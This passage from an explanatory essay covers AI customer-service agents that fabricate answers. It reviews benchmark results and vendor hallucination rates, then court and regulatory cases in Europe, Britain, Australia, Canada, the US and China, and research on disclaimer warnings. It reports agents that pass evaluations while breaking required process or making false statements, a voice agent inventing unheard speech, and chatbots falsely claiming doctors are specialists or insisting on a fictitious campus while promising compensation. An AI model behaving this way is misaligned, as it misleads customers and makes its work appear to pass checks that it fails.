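In March 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that the best model succeeded on 25.5% of the banking tasks, and the best pass^4 was 13.4%. Giving the models exactly the right documents raised the top score only to 39.7%, so most failures had a cause other than not finding the policy. By 1 December, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models within a point of it. The set-ups may differ somewhat, but success has roughly doubled in nine months, and the best models still fail about half the time.

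AI agents do worse in speech than in text. In Sierra's 2026 tests, agents that talked to callers completed 31–51% of tasks over clean audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions, while text models that reason before answering reached about 85%. The main problem was misheard names and email addresses, because an agent that can't identify the caller can't do anything else. Sierra also describes an agent losing part of a sentence to a bad connection and making up the rest, a kind of fabrication that has nothing to do with the policy documents.

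A 51% success rate does not mean a 49% fabrication rate, because an AI agent can fail a task without saying anything false. It might do nothing, or cancel the wrong card and accurately describe what it did. It can also pass after telling the customer something false, as long as the final database is correct and the required amounts appear somewhere in its messages. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could pass after processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which violates the policy.

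*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how large that gap can be. It gave seven models 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and graded the result and the process separately. For example, a customer might ask a bank to dispute a payment. Under an American rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of the complaint has to tell the customer so and say where to send it. An AI agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out gets the right result by the wrong process.

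Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process, so four out of five apparent successes contained some violation. Here too, the figure depends on how the runs are graded. A single failed check of any severity fails the whole run, a judge model makes some of the decisions, and many of the violations are missing notices rather than false statements. But a customer who is never told that she must write to the bank may lose her claim, and a count of false statements would miss that omission.

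### Rates that vendors publish

A firm that buys an AI agent often starts from a rate published by the developer of the underlying model. OpenAI published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and changed it on launch day. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, while the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get. Fortune found that OpenAI kept changing the metric afterwards.

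That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's because Artificial Analysis picks hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Astra did better on both measures, but its rate was about a fifth of its predecessor's by OpenAI's final launch-day figures and a little over half by Artificial Analysis's. Neither set of figures helps a shop much in estimating how often the model will invent a returns policy.

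Even a well-defined fabrication rate for a model can be far from the rate of a product built on it. T-Tech started from a freely available model, Qwen3.6-27B. On the company's 500 requests, the judge model flagged 68.6% of its text answers. Better instructions brought this down to 58.6%, and further training to 8.6%. When T-Tech turned off the trained version's reasoning step to cut running costs, the rate rose to 15.3%. A buyer who picks a cheaper setting than the vendor tested may therefore not get the vendor's rate.

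Published rates can also leave out whole categories of error. A test of whether answers match the supplied documents will miss outdated policies in those documents. A test of single questions won't detect a false promise that an AI agent repeats over several turns, and one without access to payment records can't detect a refund that never arrived. Before relying on a rate, a buyer should find out which questions the vendor used, what it counted as an error, who judged the answers, and how it treated questions the model declined.

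The best-known legal dispute over a published rate involved Pieces Technologies. The company sold software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes, and at least four Texas hospitals used it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

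In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office had investigated and found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate", and it said they might have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. Pieces paid nothing and denied any wrongdoing, and Healthcare Dive reported that it stood by its error rate. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure that hospital staff understood how far they could rely on them. Holland & Knight (2024) add that such disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous".

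The advertised figure illustrates most of the problems with units. The attorney general's quotation gives it as "<1 per 100,000" without saying what is being counted. If it meant statements, and a patient summary contains 40 of them, up to one summary in 2,500 could contain a severe error. If it meant summaries, the claim was 40 times stronger. The rate also depends on the definition of "severe", since a vendor can lower it by reclassifying errors as moderate. The claim would also have been very expensive to verify, because supporting a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 checked outputs with no severe errors.

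Texas relied on its general statute against deceptive trade practices rather than a special AI law, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, and treated the error rate as an advertising claim like any other. A shop that advertised its chatbot as "99.8% accurate" would be making the same kind of claim. The reported settlement terms cover what Pieces tells its customers about errors but set no maximum error rate.

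## Whether consumer law allows any false statements

In April 2010 a Hungarian customer named Szabó wanted to leave his cable television provider, UPC, and asked which period his latest annual bill covered. UPC told him the period ran until 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, but someone had typed a 2 instead of a 1. Szabó cancelled from 10 February to use everything he had paid for, and UPC billed him another 5,243 forints, about €20, for the extra weeks. He complained that he had to pay two providers for the same period, and the consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints.

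A Budapest court cancelled the fine. It reasoned that one clerical slip affecting one client was not a "practice", that UPC had not meant to mislead anyone, and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. Hungary's supreme court then asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which governs misleading conduct towards consumers throughout the EU. The European court's ruling, *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), is the best authority for the view that a firm may not lawfully give its customers any false answers. A person made UPC's mistake, but if an AI agent had invented the same date, it would be a typical fabrication.

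### The argument for zero

The argument has three premises, and the judgment supports each of them.

1. **One false answer to one customer can be a breach.** The directive prohibits misleading "commercial practices", and it defines a practice as any act, omission or representation by a trader that is directly connected with selling or supplying something to consumers. Nothing in the definition requires the trader to repeat the act or to affect a second person.
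2. **There is no threshold.** On UPC's reading, the law would begin to apply only at some number of errors or customers, and the directive contains no such number. The court thought that this would leave the law uncertain. It would also force a customer to prove that the firm had harmed other people, which is extremely difficult in practice.
3. **Intent and care do not matter.** The court called the claim that the error was unintentional "entirely irrelevant". Once a statement is misleading, an authority does not have to show in addition that the firm fell short of "professional diligence", the directive's term for the skill and care that people may expect of a trader.

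If all three hold, every misleading answer is unlawful. A firm whose AI agent misleads customers in 1% of a million conversations a year commits 10,000 breaches, and cutting the rate to 0.1% still leaves 1,000. The court also rejected two common excuses, that the customer lost very little and that he could have checked. Air Canada made the second argument when it pointed to the link in its chatbot's reply.

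This is strict liability, meaning the firm is responsible for a false statement however careful it was to avoid it. An outdated price, a misapplied refund rule or a misleading omission can break the same law, so a firm whose AI fabricates nothing could still be in breach.

The third premise is less secure than the other two. The clause about intention and negligence in Article 11 of the directive applies to orders to stop a practice. Fines come under Article 13, which requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so a country can still make punishment depend on fault. Britain did this in 2008, while it was an EU member.

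The second premise helps to explain why no European regulator is known to have published a tolerable error rate for chatbots. The directive harmonises this area of law completely, so a member country may not protect consumers less than the directive requires. A national regulator that declared an error rate of 0.5% lawful would contradict the directive. The regulator could announce that it would not pursue firms with rates below 0.5%, but those firms would still be in breach, and a competitor or consumer association could take them to court.

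### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

The argument applies to an AI agent only if the agent's answers count as the firm's own acts. The tribunal in Moffatt's case briefly said that they do. A German court has since examined the question at length, in a case about a chatbot that probably did run on a language model.

Aesthetify, a company based in Recklinghausen, offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor with a recognised specialist qualification. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. In answer to two further questions, it also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

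The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the company a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter that removed the word from replies. It called the answers a regrettable technical oversight but refused to sign an undertaking backed by a penalty, so the association sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave judgment on 12 May 2026.

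Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind its answers. It also claimed that an outside supplier had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the two doctors. If so, the answers were fabrications in the strict sense, and the company used that as a defence.

The court rejected it. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could limit its replies, as the quick repair showed. The chatbot was therefore a technical means of communication for the company, and its statements were the company's commercial acts. The judges drew on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. No person took part in producing the individual contracts there either, but the operator was still treated as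 the one acting. The judges accepted that the contract software used prewritten text and the chatbot perhaps did not, but they saw no legal difference.

The company also relied on rules that require businesses such as online marketplaces to take reasonable steps against unlawful conduct by third parties who use their sites. The court said that these rules concern third parties and that a chatbot is not a third party.

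The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the rules had applied. It reasoned that the company should have expected people considering a cosmetic procedure to ask whether the doctor is a specialist, that health care calls for especially strict standards, and that the company could reasonably have fixed the fault before launch, since it did so easily afterwards. The last argument is fair when the question is obvious, but it would be unfair as a general rule. A word filter can block almost any single fabrication once somebody has reported it, but a firm can't easily block the ones it has not thought of. The court did not have to decide about those, and it left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, as Chris Bakke did with the one-dollar car.

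The judges ordered Aesthetify to stop describing the two doctors by any of the three titles and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The court therefore demanded a rate of zero for these three statements. Each further violation can cost the company up to €250,000, but only if it is at fault.

DLA Piper finds the ruling consistent with the Canadian one. The two rulings agree on responsibility for the chatbot but apply different legal standards. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, but the German association did not have to show carelessness or that any real patient had believed the answers. The German judgment may be overturned, because the court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. It was not final as of June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

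The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes another German case, from Hamburg, in which the chatbot Grok falsely told the public that an association received government money. The court held the operator liable, but the association was the subject of the false claim, not a customer who relied on it, so the case has little bearing on customer service.

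### False answers that could affect a decision

A false answer breaches the directive only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that he would not have taken otherwise. Szabó's case easily met this test because he chose his cancellation date based on the date UPC gave him.

The test covers more than decisions to buy. Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which carries the European rules into British law with some changes, extends the term "transactional decision" to decisions about keeping a product and exercising contractual rights. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the general guide to the Act from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, lists examples such as visiting a shop, clicking through on a website and using a right to a refund. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a red kettle is in stock,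 she will probably visit the shop for nothing, and this could be a breach even though the error belongs in the lowest severity class. Falsely telling her "Your refund has been sent" may also be a breach, since it discourages her from pressing for the money. A false founding date for the company usually would not be.

The law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Such a consumer would not be misled by the offer of a Tahoe for one dollar, and probably not by a discount that a customer spent an hour extracting. But the average consumer is hypothetical, so an authority need not find a real customer who was misled.

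A larger exclusion is that these rules protect only people acting mainly outside their business. A programmer who bought Cursor would count as a consumer if it was mainly for a hobby, but not if it was for work.

If half of a firm's false answers could not affect anyone's decision, its rate of potential breaches would be half its rate of false answers. But the test depends on the content of each answer, and it does not allow a set number of false answers about prices or refunds.

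### Where the error rate matters

In paragraph 58 of its judgment, the European Court of Justice did allow countries to consider how frequent a practice was when setting a penalty, along with whether it was intentional and how much harm it did. The court left it to the Hungarian judges to decide whether UPC's fine was proportionate. In 2019 the EU added a longer list of factors to the directive, including the scale and duration of the infringement and anything the trader did to put it right.

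A firm that lowers its fabrication rate from 1% to 0.1% is still in breach, but it has a good argument for a smaller fine. It is also less likely to be fined at all, because an authority with limited staff will generally pursue a firm that misleads 10,000 customers before one that misleads 1,000.

The British system shows how much can depend on this later stage. The Act has applied to commercial practices since April 2025. On the question of breach it is as strict as the directive, and the CMA's general guide confirms that each single act counts as a practice, "whether or not these are repeated". The consequences vary with who brings the case:

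| Who acts | Possible result | Does proof of due care help the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| The CMA | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | It isn't a defence, but it can reduce the fine |
| A prosecutor, over a false or misleading statement | A fine, or up to two years in prison | Yes, it is a complete defence |
| A prosecutor, over a lack of professional diligence | The same | The prosecutor must prove knowledge or recklessness |
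| A customer who wants to undo the purchase or get a discount | Some or all of the price back | No |
| A customer who claims damages | Compensation for further loss | Yes |

The customers' rights in the last two rows still come from regulations made in 2008, because the government has not yet brought their replacement into force, according to the advice service Business Companion. These rights apply only if the false statement was a significant factor in the customer's decision to buy or pay. A customer who asks about returns a month after the purchase and receives a false answer therefore has to use another branch of law, such as negligence or contract.

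The CMA can impose fines without going to court. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says that under the draft policy the CMA grades an infringement by the harm it caused or risked and by the firm's culpability. An error rate is relevant to both because it helps to show how many customers were at risk and whether anyone was monitoring the system. CMS's *Judge, Jury and Executioner*, which covers the final policy, gives a starting point of £75,000 or 7.5% of British turnover, whichever is higher, for one category, and close to 30% of British turnover for another, called "High A". For a firm with no sales abroad, the 10% cap on worldwide turnover would keep the fine well below 30%.

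### The CMA's advice on AI agents

In March 2026 the CMA published separate guidance for businesses that use AI agents. Its main principle is that a firm is as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the software.

The rest is mostly about procedure. Firms should tell customers they are dealing with an AI agent if knowing this might affect their decisions. They should give the agent the data it needs, instruct it to respect customers' rights, and test it before launch. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its conversations and any complaints. If the agent is misleading people, the firm should quickly correct the instructions or the workflow, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

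For refund requests, the CMA suggests checking that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts. This check would catch an AI agent's promise of cash to the customer with the opened coffee machine. The CMA's example of a problem is an AI agent that does "not always" take the firm's extended returns policy into account.

The CMA's guidance is not quite consistent. It tells firms that "you must respond accurately to queries about prices, products and rights", which leaves no room for error, but its advice to monitor and refine implies that errors will happen anyway. Under the Act, a firm may break the law with its first false answer, even if it fixes the fault promptly. A manager could conclude otherwise from the CMA's warning that a firm which does not act quickly "may end up breaking the law". Prompt repair does make a fine less likely and probably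 smaller.

The guidance sets no acceptable error rate and does not define "regularly" or "quickly", so a firm that reviews 50 conversations a month can't tell from it whether that is enough. The lack of a figure is understandable, because the CMA would have to choose a unit and a severity class for it. Firms would also treat any figure as permission to make some false statements, which the Act gives the CMA no power to grant.

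### When due diligence is a defence

A firm prosecuted in Britain over a false statement has a defence under section 238 of the Act if it can prove two things. The offence must have been due to a mistake, an accident, another person's act or information, or some other cause beyond the firm's control, and the firm must have taken "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid such an offence. The defence covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and most of the other offences. It does not cover the offence of acting without professional diligence, which already requires knowledge or recklessness. A firm that never considered whether its conduct met the standard counts as reckless, so it could not safely rely on not knowing what its AI agent tells people.

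The best-known British case on such a defence is *Tesco v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971 under an older statute. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price packs and the manager failed to check. The Lords cleared Tesco because it had a proper system for supervising its shops and because they treated the branch manager as "another person" whose default had caused the offence.

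A firm with an AI agent could try to use the first half of that defence by showing how it tested and monitored the software. The second half is harder because an AI agent is not a person it can blame. The firm would have to blame its supplier, whom it must identify to the prosecutor at least seven days before the hearing, or call the fabrication a mistake or accident. Whether a fabrication is an accident is an open question. The firm neither intended nor foresaw the particular sentence, which favours the defence. But a firm that has measured a fabrication rate of 1% knows that its agent will produce about 10,000 such sentences a year, and a prosecutor could fairly argue that they are the expected result of a product the firm chose to keep using.

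A written limit on fabrications could therefore help or hurt the firm. The limit is evidence of diligence if the firm can show that it considered the cost of further precautions before setting the limit, and that it stopped the AI agent when the fabrication rate exceeded it. A limit set without reasons looks more like a decision to mislead a fixed number of customers. No reported British case has tested either kind of limit.

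### Australia and Canada

Australian law is at least as strict as European law about what counts as a breach. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. The courts do not require intent or carelessness, and the section has no separate test of whether the statement would change a purchasing decision. It also protects businesses, so programmers who bought a tool for work could rely on it. A claimant who wants damages must still show that the conduct caused a loss.

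A breach of section 18 does not lead to a fine, but a breach of section 29 can. Section 29 covers false representations about particular subjects, including prices and a customer's rights and remedies. The maximum fine for a company is at least A$50 million. A firm prosecuted for the parallel criminal offence can plead a reasonable mistake of fact, or due diligence combined with some outside cause.

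The closest Australian precedent for arguing that the machine was responsible is a 2013 case about advertising. The High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading statements in advertisements it displayed next to search results, since ordinary users would understand that the advertisers had written them. This is unlikely to help a shop whose AI agent answers a question about returns, because no advertiser wrote the answer and customers will take it as coming from the shop.

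In Canada the standard depends on the type of claim. Moffatt won in negligence, where the central issue is whether the firm took reasonable care. Under the federal Competition Act, which prohibits materially false representations to the public made to promote a product, a firm's care affects only the remedy. A court can order a careful firm to stop, but it can't impose a financial penalty if the firm proves that it exercised due diligence. The European judgment makes the same distinction in paragraph 58, but the Canadian Parliament went further by making diligence a complete defence to the penalty.

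### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law against deceptive business conduct, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct. The test does not require intent or negligence, so a false answer about a refund could meet it however carefully the firm had built the AI agent.

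In practice, federal law is much more lenient toward isolated errors than this suggests. The FTC may bring a case only if doing so is in the public interest, and a single wrong date on a bill is unlikely to qualify. It usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of the general prohibition. To recover money for customers after its own proceedings, it has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Customers can't sue under the federal statute.

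State laws fill much of the gap, and some of them consider how careful the firm was. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act lets customers sue over a list of deceptive practices, but a firm does not owe damages if it proves that the violation was an honest error, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors, and that it then corrected the violation. Good records of testing and monitoring can help a firm prove that its procedures were reasonable. Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act is more favourable to firms, because its list of deceptive acts applies to a supplier who commits them "knowingly or intentionally".

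Utah was also early in passing a law to stop firms from blaming AI for consumer law violations. A 2024 provision, published by the Utah Legislature, removes any defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", undertook the act or helped in the violation. The provision, which the legislature amended in 2026 without removing any of those three parts, applies to the statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces. Telling customers that they are talking to AI does not restore the defence. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 13-77-104* (2026), such a notice protects a firm only from action over the separate duty to disclose the AI.

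A firm can't argue that its AI agent, rather than the firm, made the statement, but it is unclear how this ban fits with the words "knowingly or intentionally". A customer or regulator may still have to show that somebody knew the statement was false, and nobody knows that when the AI first fabricates it. This changes after the first complaint, because the firm then knows.

California's version, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to civil claims in general. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, such as the supplier of the language model. The California Legislature's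 bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", and the new section does not alter that standard. In a negligence case, a claimant must still show that the firm was careless, and the firm can answer that its tests were thorough and its error rate low.

These statutes remove an argument from firms' defence but leave each underlying law as strict or as lenient as it was before. Air Canada had already lost with that argument, as the tribunal understood its case, and Aesthetify later lost with it in Hamm. The statutes do not make firms liable for whatever their AI does, although they are sometimes described that way.

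### Reasonable care in Hangzhou

The clearest ruling in favour of tolerating some false answers comes from China. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. According to City News Service, it also advised him to "file a lawsuit at the Hangzhou Internet Court". It admitted the error only after he supplied the university's own admissions information. He sued in that court for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025 and notes that the full judgment was not public. Neither side appealed.

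The most detailed account of the case is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. The court first held that the AI's promise of compensation did not bind the developer. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a promise of its own, that the developer had not used the system to convey one, and that ordinary people would not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of compensation.

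It then had to choose between strict liability, which Chinese law applies to defective products, and the ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires fault. It chose fault for four reasons:

- A general chatbot is a service without a specific purpose, and no workable quality standard exists for checking its output.
- Information is not usually dangerous in the way that the Civil Code's rules on hazardous activities assume.
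- The developer can't sufficiently predict or control what the chatbot will write.
- Strict liability might burden developers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The developer had to use the technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy. The court found no fault because the developer had used some of them, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches relevant documents before the model answers, and had put warnings where users would see them. The man's claim would probably have failed anyway, because he had not proved any loss or shown that the false answer had influenced his application.

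Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains the ruling in the same newspaper by distinguishing two duties. The developer must prevent its AI from producing content that the law forbids, and is at fault whenever the AI produces it. For accuracy, the developer only has to make suitable efforts. European consumer law, by contrast, requires accuracy whenever a false statement could sway a purchase, regardless of the company's efforts.

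Xiao Wan, a judge of the court, defends the choice by arguing that harsh liability at an early stage could discourage innovation, while a fault standard can develop as technology improves. This argument has some merit, particularly for a chatbot that people may ask about anything. But when a careful developer's chatbot makes an error, a fault standard leaves the loss with the people who believed it. It also gives developers little reason to do better than their competitors if matching common practice is enough to avoid liability.

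The reasons are much weaker for a shop's AI agent, because its purpose is specific, the shop can check its answers against a price list or returns policy, and the shop decides what it may discuss. China's consumer protection law separately requires businesses to answer customers' questions about the quality and use of their goods truthfully and clearly. A Chinese court could follow the Hangzhou ruling for developers of general chatbots and still hold a shop to a stricter standard, but the ruling does not settle whether a shop would face one.

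Under a fault standard, the error rate helps show whether the firm breached its duty. A strict rule allows a court to ignore the firm's 999 correct answers when it considers the false one. A court that asks about reasonable care has to look at the whole system, including how often the AI agent was wrong, how much harm its errors could do, and what it would have taken to prevent them. The Hangzhou court based its finding of sufficient care on the measures the developer had adopted, and the published accounts mention no error rate for the chatbot.

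## Whether a warning excuses a false answer

The Hangzhou court counted visible warnings among the measures that showed the chatbot's developer had taken enough care. Any shop can add a similar warning under its chat window, such as "This assistant uses AI and can make mistakes. Please check important information." If that warning excused the shop's false answers, it would be the easiest way to keep using an AI with a high fabrication rate.

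The argument for letting a warning excuse a false answer is that a customer who has read the warning knows an answer about refunds may be wrong, so she will look up the rule before she acts. If she doesn't, she has knowingly taken a risk, and her reliance on the answer was unreasonable. On this argument, fewer customers lose money, even fewer can claim it back, and the shop can accept a fabrication rate of perhaps 2% instead of aiming for 1%.

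The House of Lords accepted similar reasoning in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). A bank had vouched for a company's finances "without responsibility", and an advertising agency lost money by relying on the bank's statement. The Lords held that careless statements can create liability, but that the disclaimer protected the bank. However, the bank had given its opinion free of charge to a business that was not its customer. A shop that misinforms its own customer about its own refunds has a weaker case, and in Britain such a disclaimer now binds a consumer only if it is fair.

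### How people respond to warnings

Most people already know what the warning tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, only 13% said they always check its output and 24% said they rarely or never do, though the 75% who said they check at least sometimes seem to lend some support to the argument that a warning excuses a false answer. These figures are self-reported, and several of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in users checking.

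The reasons people gave are more informative. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious, but that doesn't help much when an invented policy looks normal, as Cursor's one-device rule did to many of its customers. Others check when the matter is important, so a warning may lead more people to check an answer about a $400 refund than one about a $4 refund. One respondent never checks because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step", and people probably use a shop's chat window to save time too.

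Experiments give a better idea of what a warning changes, though few resemble customer service. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, presented as coming from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

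The title overstates this result. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. With a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from about 8% to 32%, so the warning may have halved the number of changes or doubled it. Students in both groups also paid little attention to the advice, so there was little for a warning to reduce. And because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial could not test whether warned students got better at spotting wrong advice.

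Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* with 400 people recruited online. Each participant got two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. If people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell the two apart.

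On the logic questions, the reminder raised this ratio significantly. The other two interventions, highlighting the words the model was least sure of and hiding its final answer, did not. On the bean jars, the reminder made people give the advice less weight overall but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The warned group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of the group without a reminder in either task.

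This is the best experimental evidence for warnings, but it applies poorly to a shop's customers. Participants had worked out their own answer before they saw the advice, while a customer who asks about a refund usually has none. Participants could also check the advice by reasoning, which a customer can't do with a returns policy. They saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

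*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies, focusing more closely on chatbots that answer on an organisation's behalf. It finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. It cites Bo's experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That slightly undersells the reminder, which changed behaviour in both tasks. But the conclusion fits another experiment the paper describes, in which Spearing and colleagues (2025) taught people to be wary of AI as a source. People's general trust in AI fell, but specific false statements by AI influenced them as much as before.

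Blanchard and colleagues also point out that studies of real customers using a company's own chatbot are rare. Nobody can yet say how much a warning under a shop's chat window reduces the harm from false answers.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a general warning persuaded one customer in ten to check with a representative. If 1% of a million conversations contain a fabrication, and customers can't tell which, the firm receives 100,000 extra enquiries, which correct 1,000 fabrications. The other 9,000 misinformed customers still act on what they read. If the firm cuts its rate to 0.1%, the same 100,000 enquiries correct only 100. A general warning therefore becomes less worthwhile as the AI agent improves, because a growing share of the answers it casts doubt on are true.

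Customers who want to check an answer may also have nowhere to look. The buyer of the coffee machine can read the returns page, if she finds it and it is up to date. Cursor's customers had no page about device limits to read. Someone who reads "Your refund has been sent" can only wait a few days to see whether the money arrives.

### The Italian commitments

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has done more than any other European regulator to make AI companies warn their users. It investigated China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral, and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to chatbots from several other firms. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on 30 April that it had closed all three cases.

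The authority alleged that the companies had not told users clearly enough that answers might be false. It argued that this kept people from making an informed choice about using the services, particularly for questions about health, money and law, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026) explains that Mistral's warning was in the terms of service and the help centre, where few users would see it in time. DeepSeek's chat displayed a notice that the user was dealing with AI and that answers were "for reference only", but the notice was not in Italian.

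All three companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window. Mistral's reads "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses". GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports that DeepSeek will also add a banner inside conversations about legal, medical or financial matters. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations through cleaner training data, more training on questions and answers, and access to reliable outside sources. The promise, as GALA describes it, contains no target rate. The authority acknowledged that current technology can't prevent hallucinations entirely.

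Because the companies made these commitments, the authority closed the cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. According to The Next Web, a company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to about $11.6 million. Nobody ruled on whether the original notices were unlawful, so the website's description of the outcome as a "concrete precedent" is too strong. The authority also did not decide what happens to a user who reads the new warning, believes a false answer anyway and loses money.

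Some of the reasoning does apply to a shop. An AI agent that sounds certain may make customers too confident in its answers, and ADVANT Nctm's advice on visible warnings is for firms that integrate AI as well as those that develop it. A shop without a warning could conceivably face the same allegation.

But a warning would cure only that omission. DeepSeek's product is the chatbot itself, so users need to know how often it errs before choosing it. When a shop selling a coffee machine gives a false answer about returning it, the shop misstates the terms of the sale. Someone whom DeepSeek misinforms about an airline's refund rules can still ask the airline, but a customer misinformed by the airline's own chatbot has already asked the airline. Under the UPC ruling, a customer's chance to find the right answer elsewhere does not excuse the false one.

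A shop's best argument is that the average consumer is reasonably observant, and so would read the warning and not be misled. The experiments make this doubtful for ordinary answers about prices and refunds. It would also be an odd argument for a firm in Britain, where the CMA tells businesses they must answer such questions accurately.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, a German court considered the claim that users can check for themselves. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes", described subscription traps and connected the publisher with disreputable firms. Google's search box had suggested adding the word for "scam". One source the summary cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

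The publisher and a related company applied for an injunction, and LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of it on 28 May. The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because it had new wording and its own structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability unusual, but the court in Hamm had ruled similarly on Aesthetify's chatbot sixteen days earlier.

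Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know they can't trust AI blindly and need to check. The court accepted that this might be true. It rejected the defence anyway, for three reasons:

- The possibility of disproving a statement by further research does not generally relieve the speaker of liability for it. German courts already apply this to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article.
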